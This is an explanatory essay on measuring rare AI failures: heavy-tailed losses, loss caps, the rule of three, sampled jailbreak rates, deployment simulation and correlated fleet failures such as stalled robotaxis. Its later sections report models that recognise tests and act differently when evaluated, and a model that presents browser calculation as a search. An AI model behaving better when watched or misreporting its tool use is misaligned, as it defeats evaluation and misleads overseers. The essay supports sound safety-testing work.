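The best-known argument of this kind is the "dismal theorem" of the economist Martin Weitzman, from *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Nobody knows how widely the possible damages from climate change are spread, and limited data cannot settle it. Averaging over that uncertainty produces a heavy tail, even if the damages would follow a thin-tailed distribution once their spread was known. Weitzman also assumed that the harm from each further loss grows without limit as people approach having nothing. Together these assumptions imply that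 society should give up an unlimited amount today to secure a little more consumption in the future. Weitzman did not recommend doing so. Capping the possible loss makes the amount finite, but it then depends heavily on where the cap is set. Weitzman concluded that cost-benefit analyses of catastrophes deserve much less confidence than they usually get.

William Nordhaus (2009), another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the result holds only in special cases, where the tail is heavy enough and the pain of further losses grows without limit. If either condition fails, expected harm is finite and the usual analysis works. Nordhaus also found the second condition implausible, because it implies that people would pay any price to remove even the tiniest chance of a killer asteroid. In Nordhaus's climate model, catastrophe required several things to go wrong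 together, including a failure to change policy as the damage became clear.

These are good objections to an infinite answer. The last is weaker for AI agents that act faster than people can respond, such as one that empties an account in minutes. Slower harms leave time to react. Henderson and colleagues recount that when the NotPetya malware spread in 2017, companies it had not yet reached switched off their computers.

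A more general reply is that real harm always has an upper bound. A company cannot lose more than it owns, and a war cannot kill more people than are alive. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) shows how to calculate a finite average for losses that seem to have an infinite one. The method stretches the scale of losses so that the upper bound moves to infinity while losses far below it hardly change, fits a heavy tail to the stretched data, and converts the result back. Taleb and Cirillo call this average the "shadow mean" because it is not directly visible in the data. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the method to pandemics, with the world's population as the bound. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies it to wars and finds a standard deviation about three times the one calculated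 directly from the records.

The bound guarantees that a mean exists, but calculating it still requires knowing the bound and the exponent. Suppose the refund agent's errors have a = 0.7, close to the measured cyber exponents. The mean loss is about $2,500 if no error can cost more than $500,000, and about $10,400 if the bound is $50 million. Even with the larger bound, 85% of samples of 100 errors contain no loss above $500,000, and such a sample cannot show which bound is right. If the bound were known to be $50 million, the range of exponents found earlier, 0.88 to 1.32, would still give means from about $1,800 down to $205.

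Wheatley and colleagues faced the same difficulty. They put the average yearly cost of nuclear accidents at about $1.5 billion if nothing worse than Fukushima can happen, and at $5.5 billion if an accident ten times worse is possible. Their formula gives about $4 billion for the second case, but even then the average nearly triples because of an assumption that cannot be checked against the data.

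A heavy tail therefore usually means that the average exists but a short record of incidents cannot reveal it.

### What a cap on each loss does

Operators can choose a lower bound than the one nature provides. Spending limits and narrow permissions cap what a single error can cost. The mean of a loss equals the area under the curve of P(X > x), and a cap at c removes the part of that area beyond c. For any exponent other than 1, this leaves a mean of

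m × [1 + (1 − (c/m)^(1 − a)) / (a − 1)]

With a = 1.1, capping losses at 1,000 times the minimum loss m cuts the mean from 11m to about 6m. For the refund agent, a $50,000 cap lowers the average loss per error from $550 to about $300. The cap affects only one error in 2,000 and doesn't change the error rate. The shop would have to prevent 46% of all errors to get the same benefit without a cap.

| Cap on each loss | Mean, a = 2 | Mean, a = 1.1 | Mean, a = 0.7 |
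|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2m | 11m | Infinite |
| 1,000,000m | 2m | 8.5m | 208m |
| 1,000m | 2m | 6.0m | 24m |
| 100m | 1.99m | 4.7m | 11m |
| 10m | 1.9m | 3.1m | 4.3m |

Caps reduce the mean most when the tail is heaviest. They barely change it when a is 2, but when a is 0.7, lowering the cap tenfold cuts the mean by about half or more. Nagaraj and Lee find something similar in a mathematical model of AI agents in finance, where the worst-case calculation gives a finite answer only if prevention cuts off the largest losses.

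A cap also makes the average easier to estimate. Without one, exponents between 0.88 and 1.32 imply an average loss per error between $206 and infinity. With a cap of $50,000, the same exponents imply an average between about $190 and $590, a range the shop can use for planning.

The cap has to apply to the total as well as to each action. A $50,000 limit on each payment does not stop an agent from making 100 payments of that size. Taleb and Cirillo make this point about reinsurers, which cap each contract but may hold many contracts on the same source of risk.

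For stolen data, the equivalent of a spending limit is a limit on how many records one account can reach. Maillart and Sornette found that the size of the largest breaches rose more than proportionally with an organization's number of employees. They also inferred that, once thieves are inside, taking many identities is hardly more difficult than taking a few. An agent that can read only the record of the customer it is serving therefore puts far fewer records at risk than one that can search the whole database.

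Some caps only move the loss to someone else. Insurers limit what they will pay for a nuclear accident, and Wheatley and colleagues point out that losses above the limit fall on governments and society. Similarly, a contract that limits an AI company's liability to $1 million caps the company's loss, but customers can still lose far more.

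## Measuring failures too rare for ordinary tests

A cap limits the cost of each failure, but the product model also requires the failure rate. That rate is hard to measure when failures are rare, even if their severity is known. For instance, a month without errors reveals little about how often the second refund agent makes its rare $500,000 mistakes.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others, and gets through n trials without a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that the record leaves reasonably open, set this chance to 5%:

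(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the rule of three gives 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the true failure rate. If the rate were higher, a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 10,000 actions a month |
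|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.5 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 25 years |
| 1 in ten million | 30 million | 250 years |

A record with no failures, however long, cannot rule out a rate that would average three failures over a period of the same length. After a month without failures, the owner of the second agent cannot rule out an expected loss of $1.5 million a month, 3,000 times the true figure of $500.

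Good systems can also fail the test. A system with a true failure rate of one in ten million, ten times lower than a one-in-a-million requirement, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3 million trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would then need about 4.7 million trials instead of 3 million.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that agents break this assumption when their tasks depend on one another through memory or tools. Three million actions in 3,000 long runs may therefore provide far less evidence than 3 million independent trials. If all the actions in each run succeed or fail together, the 3 million actions count as only 3,000 trials, and the bound is one in 1,000.

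### Why testing cannot certify ultra-high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

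Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that make decisions rarely but can be tested quickly. A flight controller handles about ten inputs a second. If a system instead received one input a month, and each took a tenth of a second to test, testing would take 16 days with one copy rather than 114 years with 10,000. They doubted that many real systems qualify, partly because checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

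Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the rest rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give data from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the system's average time to failure at that point, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Each fix may also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can show that it did not.

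Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with the test results. For someone who starts with no information, the chance that a system with t₀ clean hours behind it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of lasting another 1,000.

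Prior evidence can improve those odds. In the simplest version of their formula, a prior belief counts as b extra hours of clean testing, so b + t₀ replaces t₀. To have even odds of a million clean hours after 1,000 hours of testing, an engineer must start with a belief worth 999,000 hours. Nearly all the confidence comes from that prior belief, which the engineer has to justify by some means other than the test.

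The obvious justification is a good record with similar products. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 92%, which is far short of what a safety-critical system needs and applies only if the new product resembles the old ones. Mathematical proofs can help, but they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave something out. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence raises confidence somewhat, but not to the level needed.

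Their argument is about demonstrating reliability, and a system may be extremely reliable even if no one can prove it in advance. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

This argument applies only partly to language models. Developers can run many copies at once and a trial may take seconds, so three million trials are feasible. But a popular model answers billions of requests a day, and a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures for every billion requests.

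### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply on a later try. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave five small models with downloadable weights 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They first took one answer per request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word. Then they sampled 10,000 answers per request with the usual randomness. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

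| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with fewer samples per request, but less safe after 1,000. A developer who relied on a short test to choose between them could pick the model that fails on more requests in heavy use.

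The 74% is a share of requests, not an error rate per answer. A request that produced one harmful answer in 10,000 counts the same as one that produced 9,000. The risk may be tiny for someone who asks once, but an attacker can use a script to keep asking. The figures are also weak evidence about the largest current models, which Angell and colleagues did not test.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used importance sampling, a standard way to estimate rare events. The tester makes the failure more common, then corrects the estimate for that change. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and Q(x) the probability that an altered, less safe model gives it. The tester samples answers from the altered model, gives each harmful answer a weight of P(x)/Q(x) and each harmless one a weight of zero, and averages the weights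 to estimate the original model's probability of giving a harmful answer.

The correction works because a harmful answer x turns up in a fraction Q(x) of the altered model's samples and carries a weight of P(x)/Q(x), so on average it contributes exactly P(x), its probability under the original model. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model does so half the time. In 500 samples from the original, the tester would probably see no harmful answers. In 500 from the altered model, the tester would see about 250, each with a typical weight of 1/5,000. Counting harmless answers as zero, the average over all 500 would be about 1/10,000.

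Angell and colleagues made the altered model by shifting the original's internal activity away from refusal. The two models must stay fairly similar, because if the original would almost never give the altered model's harmful answers, most weights are close to zero and the estimate depends on the few samples that happen to have larger ones. They therefore had the altered model write only the opening of an answer and the original write the rest, or blended the two models' word choices.

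Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. Much smaller estimates are hard to check, because 10,000 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures. They report some probabilities below one in a billion, which are less reliable for this reason. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models.

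Small changes in wording can change the probability of a harmful answer by more than the sampling error. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one wording therefore poorly predicts how often the model will give harmful answers when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

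### Forecasting from the worst test results

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst request in a large deployment from a much smaller test. Their method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, and goes as follows:

1. For each test request, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior.
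2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of test requests that score at least as high, and take the logarithm of that share.
4. Fit a straight line through these ten points.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of requests expected in use, and read off the score.
6. Convert the score back into a probability, which is the forecast for the worst of the n requests.

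The straight line assumes that the far end of the distribution has the Gumbel shape, one of three general shapes that extreme value theory allows. Under that assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the logarithm of p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% have a probability of at least 10^−8 and the top 0.1% a probability of at least 10^−4. The exponent halves from −8 to −4, so the worst of 10,000 requests should have a probability of about 10^−2, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^−1. A test that took one answer per request would almost certainly have found no failures, even though the forecast for 100,000 requests includes one that fails about one time in ten.

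Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test. Their forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Such forecasts are useful as a warning that a failure is coming, but an expected harm calculated from them could easily be ten times too high or too low.

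Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one particular sentence of dangerous instructions, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same help. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would succeed more often than not. Because each forecast relies on ten points, it is also sensitive to which requests were in the test. The method also assumes that requests in use come from the same distribution as the test requests and differ only in number.

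### Searching where failures cluster

Testers can also run fewer trials by learning which inputs cause failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this for school mathematics problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, whose title refers to 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. They wrote question templates, such as one about juggling balls, and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. For each version, they took a majority vote over several attempts as the model's answer.

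Failures clustered around certain values. On the juggling template, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues started with random versions, shifted the sampling toward values that had caused failures, repeated this ten times, and used importance weights to correct for the skewed sampling. This needed up to 156 times fewer trials than random testing, though most savings were below tenfold. On one template, two models that were each more than 99.9% reliable had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, a difference that an ordinary benchmark would miss.

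Most of the failure rates Kim and colleagues measured were 0.01% or higher, at least ten times the rate that five nines (99.999% reliability) allows. When a model never failed in a million trials, they could only report a 99% interval from zero to 5.3 failures per million, a stricter version of the rule of three. That upper limit may be too low because they drew the trials from a stored pool of answers instead of generating new ones each time. Searching for clusters helps little when failures are scattered, and they expect smaller savings for weak models and for single answers without a vote.

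*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method for estimating how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive output, which wastes computing power. The method doesn't require access to the model's weights. It breaks one rare event into several less rare ones. It runs 1,000 prompts, keeps the 10% with the longest answers, generates variations on those prompts, again keeps the top 10%, and continues until enough answers pass the target length. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, three steps brought the cutoff to 8,118 tokens (pieces of words), and about 33.5% of the answers at that stage reached the target of 20,000. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. It took 3,700 trials, and ordinary testing with the same number would have found about one such answer.

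The prompts in this calculation are artificial strings that the method builds from random numbers using a small language model. Swapping that model for another changed some estimates by up to a hundredfold. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that their probabilities can be used to compare models under the same prompts, but not to estimate rates in real use. They checked the method against ordinary sampling in four cases and claim accuracy only over the range of probabilities those cases covered.

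### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's deployment simulation, which tests a new model on users' conversations with an earlier one. The researchers removed the earlier model's last reply from each conversation and had the new model write one instead. An automated grader then checked for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as disallowed sexual content or lying about the use of tools. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations to check the predicted rates.

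OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5 across several GPT-5 models. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

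The simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates of misbehavior about as well overall as assuming they would match the previous model's. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average score was no better. It did better where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in 8 of 11 cases, and developers most need a forecast for changes that large.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterward, but this would still miss failures that only a new tool or ability makes possible.

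### When the inputs change

All these estimates hold only for a stated distribution of inputs. Kim and colleagues gave every version of a problem the same probability, Eshra and colleagues built prompts from random numbers, and Williams and colleagues used past conversations. Littlewood and Strigini had made the same point about ordinary software, whose reliability varies greatly from one user to another.

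A small change in the inputs can greatly increase a very low failure rate. Suppose a system fails once in 10 million ordinary requests but once in 100 requests of an unusual kind. If one in a million requests during testing is of that kind, the overall failure rate is 1.1 in 10 million. If the share later grows to one in 1,000, the failure rate rises about 90-fold, to about one in 100,000. A test of 3 million requests with no failures would not reveal this risk, because it would include only about three of the unusual requests.

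Ordinary drift seems to distort estimates of common failures much less. Williams and colleagues found that changes in what users asked would alone have thrown estimates for GPT-5.4 off by a factor of at most about 2.5. Most of the large errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from differences between the simulated and real software around the model. Even when they replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024, estimates were off by an average factor of only 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

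These reassuring results come from chat conversations and from misbehavior frequent enough to count. They do not cover attackers, who search for inputs the test left out, or a model that could only write text during the test and later gains access to bank accounts. A clean record with honest customers is almost no help in predicting how often the refund agent will fail once somebody discovers a message that makes it pay out.

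### When a model recognizes the test

If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, more trials give a more precise estimate of its failure rate under test but do not establish its failure rate in use.

Current models can usually tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. Many of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions.

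A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it unprompted or act on it. In 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment test runs, depending on the group of tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. In real use, it did so in 0.018% of conversations. Williams and colleagues also judged that such thoughts affected its decisions more often in the alignment tests than in simulated conversations.

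In the worst case, trials that a model recognizes as tests provide no evidence about its behavior in real use. If a model recognizes 99% of 3 million failure-free trials, only 30,000 useful ones remain. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate then rises from about one in a million to about one in 10,000.

Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a model is being tested. GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of simulated conversations to be tests, about the same rate as for real ones. Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that have since changed, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate those systems' responses to coding agents at OpenAI. When the imitating model had the original files and records, a model asked to tell the real run from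 the simulated one was right only about half the time, no better than guessing.

The grader can still miss failures. To detect deception, it often relies on the model's written reasoning to show intent, and future models' written reasoning may reveal less. If the grader catches only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n apparently clean trials is 6/n instead of 3/n. If it misses every failure of a certain kind, no number of apparently clean trials can put an upper bound on how often that kind occurs.

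## When many errors happen together

A failure rate is the same whether failures come one at a time or all at once. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day. The company should expect an average of one failure a day, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, nearly every day brings between zero and four failures, and the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 10 million. If every failure comes from one shared cause, such as a faulty update, all 1,000 agents fail on one day in 1,000 and none fails on the other 999.

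The average is the same whether or not the failures are related, because expected values add. Each of the 1,000 agents has an expected 0.001 failures per day, so the expected total is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. Correlated errors, which occur together more often than independent errors would, therefore change the spread around the average but leave expected harm unchanged, as long as each failure does the same damage regardless of what else has failed.

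### When simultaneous failures cost more

Harm often grows faster than the number of failures because the people and backups that limit the damage can handle only so many failures at once. Suppose the company's staff can take over from up to ten failed agents a day, at a cost of $50 each, and every failure beyond the tenth costs $500 because customers go unserved. If failures are independent, about one agent fails a day, and the expected cost is about $50 a day. If a shared cause makes all 1,000 agents fail together on one day in 1,000, that day costs 10 × $50 + 990 × $500 = $495,500. This averages about $496 a day, about ten times the expected cost of independent failures at the same error rate.

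The gap is larger if harm grows with the square of the number of simultaneous failures, so that ten failures do 100 times the damage of one. The average of a square equals the variance plus the square of the average. Average harm is therefore about 1 + 1 = 2 units a day when failures are independent, compared with 1,000² ÷ 1,000 = 1,000 units a day when they share a cause.

Correlation can also lower expected harm. If any failure makes the company stop work and spend $1,000 on an investigation, independent failures trigger an investigation on 63% of days, at an average cost of $632 a day. The shared cause triggers one on 0.1% of days, at an average cost of $1 a day. An analyst therefore has to know how a day's cost depends on the number of failures to tell whether correlation makes the product model's estimate too low, too high or neither.

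### How much a small correlation matters

Suppose n agents each fail with probability p, and any two of them have a correlation of r, which is 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the number of failures is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

Each agent adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the total error count, plus r × p(1 − p) for each of the n − 1 other agents. The number of pairs grows with the square of the fleet's size, so even a small r matters in a large fleet.

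The same formula gives an effective number of independent agents:

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

The share of the fleet that fails varies from day to day as much as it would in an independent fleet of this smaller size. For 1,000 agents with a 0.1% daily failure rate, the results are:

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of daily failures | Effective number of agents | Expected harm if harm grows with the square |
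|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 3.3 | 91 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 102 |
| 1 | 32 | 1 | 1,000 |

As the fleet grows, the effective number of independent agents approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between the agents' errors. With a correlation of 0.01, a million agents count as fewer than 100 independent ones.

The same value of r can describe fleets with very different worst days. A correlation of 0.01 could mean that on one day in 11 something makes the agents more error-prone, and about 11 of them fail. It could also mean that failures are nearly independent except on one day in 100,000, when the whole fleet fails. Both patterns average one failure and about 12 units of squared harm a day, but a manager would notice the first pattern within weeks and would probably never see the fleet-wide failure in the second.

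A large fleet also provides less evidence about shared failures than its size suggests. If 1,000 agents run for a year without a failure, and failures are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 365,000 on each agent's daily failure rate. But the same year provides only 365 daily observations of whether a shared cause occurs, so the upper bound on its daily probability is 3 in 365, or about 0.8%, no matter how many agents are running.

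### Errors within one run

Errors can also depend on one another within a single agent's work. The simplest assumption is that they don't, and Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that it fitted the available data fairly well. The data came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of a task by how long a person needs to do it. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of such work, however much it has already done. This chance is the hazard rate. If h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

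2^(−t/h)

Setting the success rate to 99% gives t = h × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5, or about h/69. An agent that completes half of all 12-hour tasks would therefore reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 10 minutes or less. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, where failing any one can fail the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

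Later data made the constant hazard rate model look too optimistic about short tasks. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks of about 12 hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of a little over an hour. A constant hazard rate would put the 80% figure at nearly four hours. The conflict is weaker than it appears, because METR also found that other reasonable curves lower the 50% figure by up to 35% and raise the 80% figure by up to 100%. Changes of that size would together nearly close the gap.

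Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter k determines whether the hazard rate falls (k < 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k > 1) as a task goes on. The estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6. This persuaded Ord to abandon the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

With k at 0.6, the task length for 99% success is about 1/1,160 of the length for 50%. For an agent that completes half of all 12-hour tasks, that is 37 seconds instead of 10 minutes. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it gives a task length for 99% success that is 20 times longer. He concludes that nobody really knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability. Better data may be slow to arrive. In March 2026, METR had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In November, *AI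 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

The curves have a deeper problem, which Zhao (2026) worked out mathematically in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. A curve of success against task length mixes changes in the hazard during a task with differences between tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant hazard that gives a half-life of 10 hours, and half are hard, with a constant hazard that gives a half-life of one hour. The agent then succeeds on 56% of two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, doubling the length would square the success rate, giving 31% for four-hour tasks. The actual figure is 41%, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy kind. Someone who saw only the curve would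 conclude that the hazard falls during a task, although it is constant in every task.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run, so an agent succeeds on both about as often as on a single two-hour task. If the hazard rises during a run, the second hour is riskier than the first, so the chance of succeeding on both one-hour runs matches that of a single task shorter than two hours. For the strongest models in METR's newer data set, Zhao's typical estimate of that task's length was about 1.4 hours.

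No model's results clearly pointed to a falling hazard, and results for nine of the ten strongest models pointed to a rising one. But when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on, not tasks with estimated times, none of the ten models' results pointed to a rising hazard. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. An apparently rising hazard may only mean that difficulty grows faster than the time people need. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI models hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily.

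The repeated runs do show that attempts at the same task are far from independent. Zhao reports, from the same analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, that 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected under independence. An agent that fails a task will probably fail it again. One of METR's alternative models accounts for this by assuming a correlation of 0.1 between attempts, which makes the usual eight attempts at a task equivalent to about 4.7 independent ones.

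### When one mistake leads to another

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) report direct evidence that a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came up. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and most models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model in the first test, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

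To find out why, the researchers edited the models' records of their own earlier answers. When the record had no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. The more errors the researchers planted, the further accuracy fell. Length had little effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, but they still made more mistakes when their earlier answers contained errors.

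Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most current agents reason this way, so the effect may be much weaker in them. The running-total task is also far simpler than office work, but Sinha and colleagues found the same pattern in more realistic agent tests, such as online shopping.

Where this kind of dependence occurs, it raises the average number of errors as well as the spread, because the first error changes the chance of the next. Suppose an agent gets 0.1% of its steps wrong until its first mistake and 5% wrong afterward. About 63% of 1,000-step runs still contain at least one error, the same as with a constant rate of 0.1%, but the average number of errors per run is 19 instead of 1. Short test runs would miss nearly all of this increase, because the agent gets only 0.12% of its steps wrong over 10 steps, compared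 with 1.9% over 1,000.

The operator can limit the damage by periodically restarting the agent with a clean record. Splitting the 1,000 steps into ten separate runs of 100 would cut the average from 19 errors to about 3.3. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns from the record reduced the effect, but this isn't always possible when the agent needs the record of what it has done.

### Fleets that stop together

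Driverless taxis offer some of the clearest cases of many copies of one system failing at once. On March 31, 2026, more than 100 taxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan, some in heavy traffic. Passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes because they could not open the doors or were afraid to get out. The city's traffic police said the first reports came at 8:57 p.m., according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), which had no explanation for the failure.

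A condition outside the cars can make many of them fail at once, just as a fault inside them can. After the July 4 fireworks in San Francisco, dozens of Waymo robotaxis got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reported that cars ran out of charge and blocked the streets. According to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, tow trucks had to remove some of them, Waymo blamed the congestion, and nobody reported injuries. Harm probably grew faster than the number of failures, because each car that lost power in the road worsened the congestion for those still running.

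In both cases, the failure rate per car over a year could be tiny and still be a poor guide to what the city has to prepare for. One tow truck can handle a single stranded car, but a hundred cars stranded at once need a hundred trucks or a long wait.

More testing in one city may not remove the risk in the next. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes Waymo's continuing expansion, which has reached 15 US cities, and the unexpected situations its cars keep encountering there. Human drivers in an unfamiliar situation make different choices, some of them bad, but cars with the same software are likely to make the same choice, so a bad one can stop them all.

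Central control has benefits too. On November 18, 2026, as heavy rain flooded streets around San Francisco Bay, Waymo suspended its whole Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists one car that blocked a flooded intersection and another that the conditions disabled. Waymo had followed the storm in advance and had already reduced the number of cars on the road. As in Wuhan, every car stopped serving passengers, but this time the company stopped the service as a precaution. A city full of independent taxi drivers could not have done that so quickly. A company can also correct a fault in every car with one update, although a bad update spreads just as fast.

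### What a larger fleet cannot dilute

Banks and insurers usually become safer by spreading their risk over more loans or policies. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this fails for a fleet of agents that share one model. A fault in the model affects all the agents at once, so adding more agents, however many, does not reduce the risk from that fault.

The measure of risk is expected shortfall, the average loss within the worst stated fraction of outcomes. The table illustrates the result for the example of 1,000 agents, giving the average share of the fleet that fails on the worst 0.1% of days. In the last column, half of each agent's failures are independent, and the other half come from a shared cause that stops the whole fleet one day in 2,000.

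| Agents | All failures independent | Half of failures from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.57% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 0.14% | 50% |
| 10 million | 0.10% | 50% |

In each of these cases, an average of 0.1% of the fleet fails per day. If failures are independent, the share that fails on any given day gets closer to that average as the fleet grows. But a shared cause still makes 50% of the fleet fail when it occurs, however many agents the company adds.

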